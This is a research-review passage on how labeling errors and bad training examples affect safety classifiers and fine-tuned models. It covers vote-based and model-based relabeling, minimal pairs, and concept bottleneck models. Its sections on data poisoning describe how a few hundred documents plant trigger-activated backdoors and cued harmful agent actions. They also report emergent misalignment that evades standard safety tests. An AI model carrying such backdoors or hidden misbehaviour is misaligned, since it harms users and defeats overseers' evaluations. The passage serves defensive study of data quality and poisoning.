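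New examples win at every error rate in this calculation, provided they cost nothing beyond the label. The result changes for logistic regression trained until it fits every label. The table gives the angle to the true direction for $R=32$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, using the same approximation as before:

| Labels bought per class | Difference of means | Logistic regression, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
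| 16 requests, one label each | 67° | 72° |
| 16 requests, three labels each | 61° | 65° |
| 48 requests, one label each | 54° | 71° |

As before, more requests help the difference of means but hardly help fully trained logistic regression, which benefits more from having fewer wrong labels.

In experiments, relabeling existing examples has sometimes helped more than labeling new ones, and sometimes less. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labeling errors. On a mushroom dataset, starting with 100 examples and annotators who were right 60% of the time, extra votes on the same examples helped more than new examples. With 50 examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, new examples helped more.

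Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labeling each example once is the better choice when annotators are accurate enough. They also cite work by Lin and colleagues, who argue that the best choice depends on how flexible the classifier is, as the table suggests. Khetan and colleagues' method estimates each annotator's error rate from how often the annotator disagrees with the trained model, then retrains the model using those estimates. It needs many labels from each annotator, which a set of 32 examples can't provide. In *ActiveLab* (2023), experiments that started with 500 labeled examples compared labeling only new examples with a mix of labeling new examples and relabeling old ones. The accuracy gap between the two was larger when annotators were less reliable.

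New examples for safety research usually cost money, because someone has to write the harmful request or find a convincing case of deception. If 20% of labels are wrong and the concept is estimated with a difference of means, collecting three votes per example is better value than adding singly labeled examples once a new example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If no new examples are available, three votes on each of 16 requests per class still raise the effective sample size from 5.8 to 10.0.

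Sheng and colleagues also found that keeping a split vote as a pair of weights usually beat a majority vote when annotators were right 60% of the time, but had no advantage at 80%. The effective sample size follows a similar pattern. With five votes per request, it is 0.17 for weights and 0.13 for a majority vote at 60% accuracy, and 0.74 for weights and 0.78 for a majority vote at 80%.

It also helps to choose which examples get more votes. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the examples with the most divided votes wastes effort on a few contested examples and never revisits unanimous mistakes. If annotators are right 60% of the time and the classes are equally common, three matching votes are right only 77% of the time. The best rule combined uncertainty about the votes with uncertainty in a trained model's prediction. When annotators were right 60% of the time, this rule gave an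 average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every example received the same number of votes.

These calculations assume independent errors. Suppose instead that all three annotators misread the same 10% of requests, and that their other mistakes are independent and bring each person's error rate to 20%. A majority vote lowers the error rate only to about 13%, and three quarters of the remaining errors are the shared ones. The errors it removes are mostly random, and random errors do less damage.

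*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes sending suspect examples back for several rounds of labeling. It treats repeated labels from one expert as equivalent to labels from several people. That may be true for accidental errors, but an expert who misunderstands the definition will give the same wrong answer each time.

### Language models as relabelers

Language models can check thousands of labels in minutes, and several recent projects use them to relabel safety data. *Protect* (2025), which describes a safety filter for companies, reports that manual audits of public datasets found many labels based on keywords instead of context. The team used a teacher model to relabel the texts, changing some labels from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe. The keyword-based labels are an example of the "kill" problem in real data. A model that reads the whole request can correct them if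 it doesn't rely on the same keywords.

Relabeling can also focus on the examples that matter most. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) searches a collection of about 108,000 training examples for those that lead a classifier to make mistakes. GPT-4o relabels these examples, and its label replaces the original if the two differ. The paper acknowledges that GPT models can miss hate aimed at individuals and misread sarcasm. Since no human confirms the changes, such mistakes enter the training data.

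*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) tests labels less directly, by putting an example and its label in the prompt and having the model label the same example again. The model could copy the label it was given, so when it gives a different one, the original is suspect. For emotion labels, human reviewers preferred GPT-4's label to the original in 41 of 56 comparisons. The paper also applies the method to harm labels for texts about LGBTQ people, where a slur can be an insult or a word that the group has reclaimed.

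Automated labels may be least reliable on disguised requests. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and agreed with 72.5% of the labels. They changed labels from safe to harmful at a rate of 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which hide their purpose, and 7.0% for ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the disguise misleads automated labelers more than people. If so, relabeling with a similar model would leave these errors in place, and the mislabeled prompts would all have the disguise in common.

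Asking several models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The reference answer was the majority among 100 people. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ models is about

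$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} .$$

On the main dataset, $\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise that to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are minority opinions. But a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, gave a similar result of 2.0 independent votes.

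*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that ten open-weight models provide as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. The three models that judged the grammar dataset came from three different developers, which reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

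It is safer to have models pick which examples to review and people decide the labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The team found errors in about 42% of the examples they checked, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Their system directs human reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong, which substantially reduced the work of reviewing without lowering its quality. A researcher can read every example in a set of 32 requests, and the possible errors a model flags are most useful as questions to answer while reading.

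### Pairs that differ only in what decides the label

If the errors follow a pattern, rewriting the set as *minimal pairs* may be easier than repairing it. The two texts in a minimal pair differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "How do I kill a cat?" and "How do I kill a cat's fleas?" both contain "kill", so the effect of that word largely cancels out.

Pairing also reduces random error. If the two texts in a pair share 80% of their scatter, $R$ falls from 32 to 6.4, and 16 pairs give as accurate an estimate of the direction as 80 unpaired examples per class. The cosine between the estimated and true directions rises from 0.58 to 0.85 with correct labels, or from 0.39 to 0.69 if the labels of 20% of the pairs are swapped.

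Swapped labels shorten the vector just as they do in unpaired sets. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs contain a supposedly harmless text that is as harmful as its partner, those pairs contribute nothing on average, and the vector keeps a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its length. Pairs whose harmful request is too mild, like some of those in Wu and Wei's dataset, similarly weaken the vector.

Pairing also doesn't remove cues in the words that differ between the two requests. A writer who turns harmful requests into harmless ones may make the same edit repeatedly. Wu and Wei had Claude write more than 500,000 pairs and kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side. Once a word's surplus on one side reached 30 pairs, later pairs had to use it on the other side or on both. For example, one pair uses "own" in both requests, which are about how people get cash out of an account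 "they do not own" and one "they jointly own". Even so, pairs with "own" only in the harmless request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmful request by 14,815. Later editing cut this surplus to 5,988.

Pairs generated from a template can also contain cues to the label. Wu and Wei made false statements by replacing the correct answer with one that is true of someone else. For statements about given names, a classifier that saw each statement without its partner still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.85. It could do this from the spelling, because a person called Genichi Kawakami is unlikely to have the given name Angelo.

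The method also can't check the definition of the concept. Whoever writes the pairs decides where harmless ends and harmful begins, so a writer who misunderstands the boundary will misplace it in every pair. Wu and Wei's policy dataset includes the definition in each example. The two examples in a pair have the same content but different policy clauses, and each label depends on whether the content violates the clause shown. A probe therefore can't separate the two examples by how harmful the content is.

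With 16 pairs, a researcher can check for leftover cues by hand, listing the words that appear on only one side and rewriting a few pairs whenever the same word keeps appearing there. A second person can then read the 32 texts separately, in random order, and label them using the written definition. If any of these labels differ from the originals, the text or the definition needs to be clearer.

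## How many bad training examples does it take to change a model's safety behavior?

The number depends on whether the good examples contradict the bad ones. If every bad example contains a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, their number matters and their share of the data hardly does. About 250 such documents were enough to teach a simple behavior to models of very different sizes. If the bad examples are wrong answers mixed with right answers to similar questions, their share matters more. In experiments at OpenAI, GPT-4o began to behave badly in general when a quarter of the answers in its health training data were wrong, or when three quarters were wrong in its code training data. These percentages don't carry over well to other data. A model that passes the usual tests can also still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

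### 250 documents at every model size

Studies of data poisoning used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase.

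The trigger worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Larger models normally train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger started to work at a similar stage of training in all of them, after the model had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

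In a second series of experiments, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a different behavior, switching from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to safety training. Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmful requests, except that some examples combined a harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer. Increasing the rest of the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the trigger worked. For $k$ bad examples in a set of $n$, the best simple formula that the researchers found was

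$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}} .$$

According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 bad examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same range. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 bad examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

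### Why a trigger differs from a mislabeled concept

It would be a mistake to conclude that 250 wrong labels will corrupt any safety dataset. Suppose a training set contains $k$ bad answers and $m$ good answers to requests that the model can't tell apart. If the model gives the bad answer with probability $p$, the usual training loss is

$$-k\log p - m\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = k/(k+m)$. With 250 bad answers among 1,000, the best-fitting model gives the bad answer 25% of the time. With 250 among 100,000, it does so 0.25% of the time. Each good answer pulls against the bad ones, so the share decides the outcome.

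Good examples don't offset the bad ones when the bad ones contain a rare trigger phrase. No good example contains the phrase, so $m=0$ for requests that contain it, and the best fit is $p=1$ however large the rest of the dataset is.

A linear model suggests why one bad example isn't enough. Let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be its weight. Each training step changes $v$ in proportion to $t$, so examples without the trigger don't change it. The size of $v$ therefore depends on the number of triggered examples and the size of the steps. Souly and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When they raised the step size for GPT-3.5 Turbo 16-fold, the number of bad examples needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20.

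Real networks differ from the linear model because ordinary examples also change parameters that the trigger relies on. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on a long run of harmless data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. In another test, 100 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English reduced the rate of the planted switch to German to below 30%.

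Accidental labeling errors can fit either case. Random errors resemble the first, since correct labels on similar requests contradict them. An annotator who marks every question containing "kill" as harmful creates something closer to a trigger. If no harmless "kill" question in the set is labeled correctly, nothing teaches the model to answer such questions, and adding thousands of correct labels on other topics won't help. By this reasoning, systematic errors should be measured by their number and random errors by their percentage of the set. However, Souly and colleagues tested only deliberate triggers, and their results may not apply to an ordinary word, which has many other associations.

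### The number depends on the behavior

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 fine-tuning examples for planting a tendency to comply with harmful requests. The threshold stayed roughly constant for sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with one billion and eight billion parameters. A more complicated behavior required far more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent 161 times to see when it would learn to take an extra, harmful action in response to a cue. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

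Those runs varied the numbers of good and bad examples separately, so they help distinguish the effect of the bad examples' count from that of their share of the data. The count determined whether the agent learned the harmful action. Even when 750 bad examples made up 49% of the data, the agent didn't reliably learn it. The balance between good and bad examples determined whether the agent largely limited the action to its cue. Of the 36 successful runs in which bad examples did not outnumber good ones, 31 produced agents that almost never took the harmful action without the cue. When bad examples outnumbered good ones, only 7 of 27 did.

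Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data ended with almost the same training loss, but the agents took the harmful action in 23% to 99.7% of cases with the cue, depending on the run. A developer who trains once and sees no problem could easily have been lucky.

Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a planted habit of misclassifying text took hold almost completely in models with one billion and four billion parameters but reached only 2% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, the model most susceptible to another planted behavior. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behavior that had to survive later training. It appeared on 1.4% of test prompts with 2,500 documents and on about 20% with 200 times as many, each in a single run.

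### Good and bad answers in the same set

Emergent misalignment, which Kowal and colleagues tried to reduce by filtering the training data, needs no trigger. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer, then asked it 44 questions that were unrelated or loosely related to the training data. Another model graded the responses for malicious intent and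 for illegal or unethical suggestions. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This matters for manual review of training data, because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. Part of the difference may come from the grading, however. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the graders counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

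Wang and colleagues tested how much of a dataset has to be correct by varying the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. For code, it appeared only at 75% (4,500 examples), and it was mild. The researchers stress that 25% is not a lower bound, since poisoning experiments have changed models with much smaller shares of bad data.

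Changes inside the model appeared with fewer bad examples than changes in its behavior did. The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and looked for features that had become more active. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the bad behavior. In the mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

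A developer could use such a feature as an early warning, since a few hundred bad answers make it more active even when they are mixed with thousands of good ones. But higher activity doesn't mean the model is behaving badly yet, and the team chose this feature because they already knew which models had become misaligned.

### Dilution can hide the problem

A model may also score zero on standard questions because they are the wrong questions to ask. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary, harmless chat in different proportions. They asked each model eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the insecure code examples.

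| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt (up to 90% insecure code) | Python-string prompt, 20% insecure code | Python-string prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python-string prompt when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

For GPT-4o, raising the share of bad data from 20% to 90% barely changed the result under the Python-string prompt. This fits the argument about triggers. The harmless chat contained no code, so it taught the model how to answer other requests without contradicting the lesson that code-like requests get malicious answers.

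OpenAI's mixtures, by contrast, combined insecure code with secure code and wrong health advice with correct advice, so the good answers contradicted the bad ones. That may be why the share of bad data mattered so much. Judging by their mixture results, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with prompts that imitate the bad data, so they too could have missed some conditional misbehavior below their thresholds.

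Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues resembles a systematic labeling error. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when the person in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt didn't require an answer about food. The model had connected a broader pattern of bad behavior to fish, the one feature the bad examples shared.

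Anyone checking a model trained on doubtful labels should write test prompts that resemble the doubtful examples, because all of these models would have passed a general safety test.

### Which bad examples matter

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether all bad examples have the same effect, as this section has assumed so far. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from the OpenAI datasets, and about 45% of its answers to the 44 test questions were then misaligned. They scored each training example with influence functions, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

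| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to the classifier | about 47% |

Removing 1,180 bad examples could therefore make the model better or worse, depending on which ones were removed. Removing the least influential examples increased misalignment because influential examples made up a larger share of the remaining data. A model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned, but less so.

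The most influential examples in the ranking look more obviously bad to a human reader than the least influential ones. One of the most influential is advice to a digital marketer to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential is a reply that recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced ones. An annotator in a hurry might well accept that poor advice. If the pattern holds for other data, borderline labeling errors do less damage than obvious ones.

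Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing by influence did. The link between obvious wrongness and influence also seems to conflict with the OpenAI result that subtle errors are slightly worse than obvious ones. The two studies used different models, graders and definitions of subtlety, so it is unclear which result would apply to a new dataset.

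Examples differ in influence partly because some teach the narrow task better than others. Paulo and colleagues found that a model trained on the least influential fifth of examples also gave bad career advice less often, with the rate falling from about 95% to just under 80%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increased as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely. Examples that a model learns easily may have a larger effect on all of its behavior.

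### A better classifier that filtered no better

Paulo and colleagues also built a set that was half good and half bad advice. This is closer to a labeling problem, because the task is to find the bad half. WildGuard, the safety classifier from the table above, separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, while influence scores reached 0.9171. Yet when the researchers used each method to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, removing those chosen by influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more.

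Half of the data was bad and only a fifth of the full set was removed, so both methods removed almost nothing but bad advice. All of the examples the classifier removed were bad, as were about 96% of those the influence method removed. The methods removed different bad examples, and the ones the influence method removed were more harmful.

If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, discarding the half of the data with the highest influence scores would leave about 16% of the bad examples. Discarding the half that the classifier rates most harmful would leave less than 1%. On this result, influence scores are better when a developer can remove or reread only a small part of the data, and a good classifier is better for removing all the bad advice.

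Influence scores also usually work best when they come from the model being filtered for. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from ten other models in the Qwen and Llama families with OLMo's. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, it was sometimes negative, while two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the most dangerous examples in a dataset therefore can't be expected to hold for every model, although filtering with another model's scores still helped, usually to a lesser degree.

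### Count or share, once more

When Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo on their smallest sample of the bad career advice, a random 5% or about 295 examples, the model became about as misaligned as with all 5,900. When OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 bad answers mixed with 5,700 good ones, its misalignment score stayed at zero. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, but the number of bad examples was nearly the same, which suggests that the good answers prevented the misalignment.

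The half-good set supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on only the least influential fifth of that set. About 4% of those examples were still bad advice, but the model showed no misalignment.

OLMo changed little when it saw only 1% of the bad advice, or 59 examples, once each. When the team repeated the examples until the model had received as much training as with the full set, the 59 most influential examples produced most of the full effect, while the 59 least influential still had barely any. This matters for small safety sets because developers usually train on them for several passes. Repetition can make a few flagrant errors affect a model as much as many would, although these 59 examples were not mixed with good advice.

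### Objections from format and length

Two works from 2026 question how general these findings are. In one, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training data but not its content. For example, bad medical advice became a programming task whose answer contained the same advice, and insecure code became a conversation in which someone asks for coding help. Data in the advice format caused significantly more misalignment, and the change of format cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

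This makes the OpenAI thresholds hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues attributed the weaker effect of code to how they had generated the data. Li and colleagues' result suggests that the format was also partly responsible, since the test questions mostly ask for advice or opinions and so resemble health questions more than programming tasks. If so, a threshold of 25% or 75% is specific to a pairing of training data and test questions, and a developer can't apply it to another dataset.

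Li and colleagues could predict which questions would draw harmful answers by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This agrees with the fishing trip and Python string results, where misalignment also spread from the bad examples to whatever the model represents as similar and weakened with distance.

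Li and colleagues also doubt that there is one direction for misalignment. Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets had nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for data in similar formats, with a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in one OLMo model. Between medical advice and insecure code, the cosine was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.28%.

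Researchers still dispute whether emergent misalignment amounts to adopting a bad character. Li and colleagues argue that it does not, because models they prompted to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its attempt to predict the damage from the data failed, because a geometric score computed for each example on the model before fine-tuning did not rank the most harmful training sets above a harmless one.

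The other objection concerns recovery. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely undid the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw something similar when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect.

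Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Their experiments used one model and mainly one subject, though they report similar trends for medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues give another reason to distrust quick repairs. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code.

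### What survives

Emergent misalignment is still a well-supported finding, since both groups of critics reproduced it. The finding that some bad examples do more damage than others is also fairly secure, because Paulo and colleagues confirmed it by retraining on three datasets and in several model families. Their comparisons kept the data format the same, so Li and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. They got almost the same results when they repeated the filtering with the number of training steps held constant, and an example's length was a weak predictor of its effect.

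The exact thresholds and the easy repair have much weaker support, and support for the warning at 5% bad data falls in between. The warning came from a single feature in GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues found it for both code and health advice, which partly answers the objection about format. Misalignment directions transferred poorly between formats in other models, so a developer should still test such a feature on data like their own before relying on it.

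It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the errors themselves. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using the highest-voted answer to each question in one set and the most down-voted in another. The down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after a few steps of training on harmless human-written data. Because correct data can also change a model's behavior, a developer who wants to measure the effect of labeling errors needs to compare the fine-tuned model with a second model trained on the same examples with the errors corrected, not just with the original model.

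## What do labeling errors do to models trained around named concepts?

Some models are trained with an internal unit reserved for a concept, and labels tie the concept's name to that unit. Random labeling errors seem to do little harm when the labels only organize patterns that the model also learns from unlabeled data. They do far more harm when the model computes its answers from the named units. In one study, flipping 20% of the labels at random cut a bird classifier's accuracy from 74% to 50%. Other training methods keep the answers fairly accurate despite such errors, but the units no longer match their names. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images.

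### A hundred labels for a learned code

A *disentangled representation* uses a separate number for each property that varies in the data. For pictures of a simple shape, one number might change only with the shape's size and another only with its position. Researchers usually look for such a representation with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. An extra penalty during training makes the numbers more likely to carry separate information. This method doesn't need labels, but earlier theoretical work showed that unlabeled data can't guarantee a disentangled representation without further assumptions.

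In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models to test whether a few labels could fill this gap. They used four picture collections in which the true value of every property is known, and labeled 100 or 1,000 pictures from each. A hundred pictures made up 0.01% to 0.5% of a collection.

They used the labels in two ways. In the first, they trained many autoencoders without labels and used the labels only to pick the best one. In the second, they also added a term to the training loss:

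$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i\log\sigma(r_i)+(1-z_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i))\bigr].$$

Here $z_i$ is the labeled value of property $i$ (scaled to between 0 and 1), $r_i$ is the $i$-th number in the code, and $\sigma$ maps that number to the same range. The term therefore assigns each property to a chosen number in the code.

The team then degraded the labels. The table shows how often training with the labels gave a better-disentangled code than using them only to pick a model. A rate of 50% would be a tie, and each range covers four types of autoencoder.

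| Labels | 100 labeled pictures | 1,000 labeled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54–65% | 74–75% |
| Rounded to at most five values | 50–61% | 63–75% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 50–63% | 64–73% |
| Only two properties labeled | 34–48% | 47–69% |
| Values renumbered in a random order | 31–40% | 42–48% |

These win rates mostly compare two uses of the same flawed labels, so they don't show how much the flaws hurt performance. Locatello and colleagues report that rounded, random and missing values did not significantly worsen either method. Theirs is one of the few tests of wrong labels in a set as small as 100, although it covers only one error rate.

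The method probably tolerated errors because the labels only needed to steer each property, such as size or position, toward its own number. The autoencoder already had to store those properties to rebuild the picture. In one of the collections, a network trained only on correctly labeled pictures did worse than the methods that also used unlabeled ones.

Scattered random errors mostly did not cancel the benefit of the labels, but a consistent error did, as the last row of the table shows. If the sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, each label still identifies a size, but the loss treats labels as quantities and so pushes the code toward a false order. Training with such labels usually did worse than using them only to pick a model, which the renumbering doesn't affect.

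### When the answer depends on the named units

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list. To identify a bird, it might predict "grey back" and "orange beak" and then infer the species from them. A person who spots a wrong concept can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested how labeling errors affect this design. Their main dataset has 5,994 training photos of 200 bird species, each with 112 yes-or-no concept labels. That gives about 670,000 concept labels but only about 30 photos per species. They flipped concept labels at random and changed the same share of species labels. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and species labels together.

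| Flip rate | Concepts predicted correctly | Species identified correctly | Species correct after a person fixes every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The concepts also became harder to tell apart inside the network. A score for how well its internal representations match the true concepts fell from 84.3% with correct labels to 58.4% at a 40% flip rate.

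Models trained on a second dataset, with 50 kinds of animals, were less affected by labeling errors. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% at a 20% flip rate and to 41.9% at 40%. The dataset has about 750 photos per animal, which gives random errors more chance to average out, although telling 50 animals apart may also be an easier task.

In the bird data, a drop of 11 points in concept accuracy was enough to ruin the answers because the errors were concentrated. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if it loses more accuracy than average, and about 23% of concepts did. At a 40% flip rate, the network predicted only 39.6% of the susceptible concepts correctly, compared with 98.6% of the others. Some concepts will always lose more than average, so the size of this gap is more informative than the existence of the group. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most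 for identifying the species were all susceptible.

The researchers suspect that concepts susceptible to labeling errors are more ambiguous. Rarity may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of the photos and 20% of labels flip. Correct "yes" labels then make up 8% of the data and false ones 18%, so 69% of the "yes" labels are wrong. If the concept appears in half of the photos, only 20% of the "yes" labels are wrong. Rare features are often the ones that distinguish one species from another.

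If all 30 photos of a species share the same true concepts, a majority vote over their labels is almost never wrong at a 20% flip rate. Most of the accuracy lost at that rate was therefore avoidable in principle, and taking the majority label for each species before training might have recovered much of it. At a 40% flip rate, the majority vote is wrong for about 14% of the concepts, so the wrong labels had destroyed some of the information.

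Human correction also recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy rose only to 53.1% when a person fixed every concept in every photo, compared with 74.3% for an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. Fixing the concepts doesn't change the rule the model uses to identify a species from them, which it also learned from the wrong labels. For example, "grey back" had been among the most useful concepts for identifying one sparrow, but it received hardly any weight after training with 40% errors.

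### Good answers from units that don't fit their names

In the experiments above, the team trained the concept predictor and the final rule separately. Training both together, with one loss for the concepts and another for the species, changed the result:

| Flip rate | Species correct, separate training | Species correct, joint training | Concepts correct, separate training | Concepts correct, joint training |
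|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

Joint training lets the network pass any useful information through a unit, whatever concept the unit is named after. It protected the accuracy of the species predictions, but the units predicted their named concepts only slightly better than a coin flip would. Anyone who checked only the species predictions would have preferred the jointly trained model, even though its explanations were much worse.

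A test with machine-made labels supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the concepts for each species and report that its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. (Coin flips would match about half of yes-or-no labels, so this figure probably measures something narrower, such as overlap among the concepts marked "yes".) A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, a smaller drop in accuracy than when 10% of labels were flipped at random.

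One likely reason is that ChatGPT labeled whole species, so all photos of a species received the same labels. A consistent pattern of labels can identify a species even if the labels are wrong. In a safety model, a unit called "deception" could likewise respond to fiction and still help the model give good answers. The unit's accuracy has to be tested against separate labels for deception.

### Remedies

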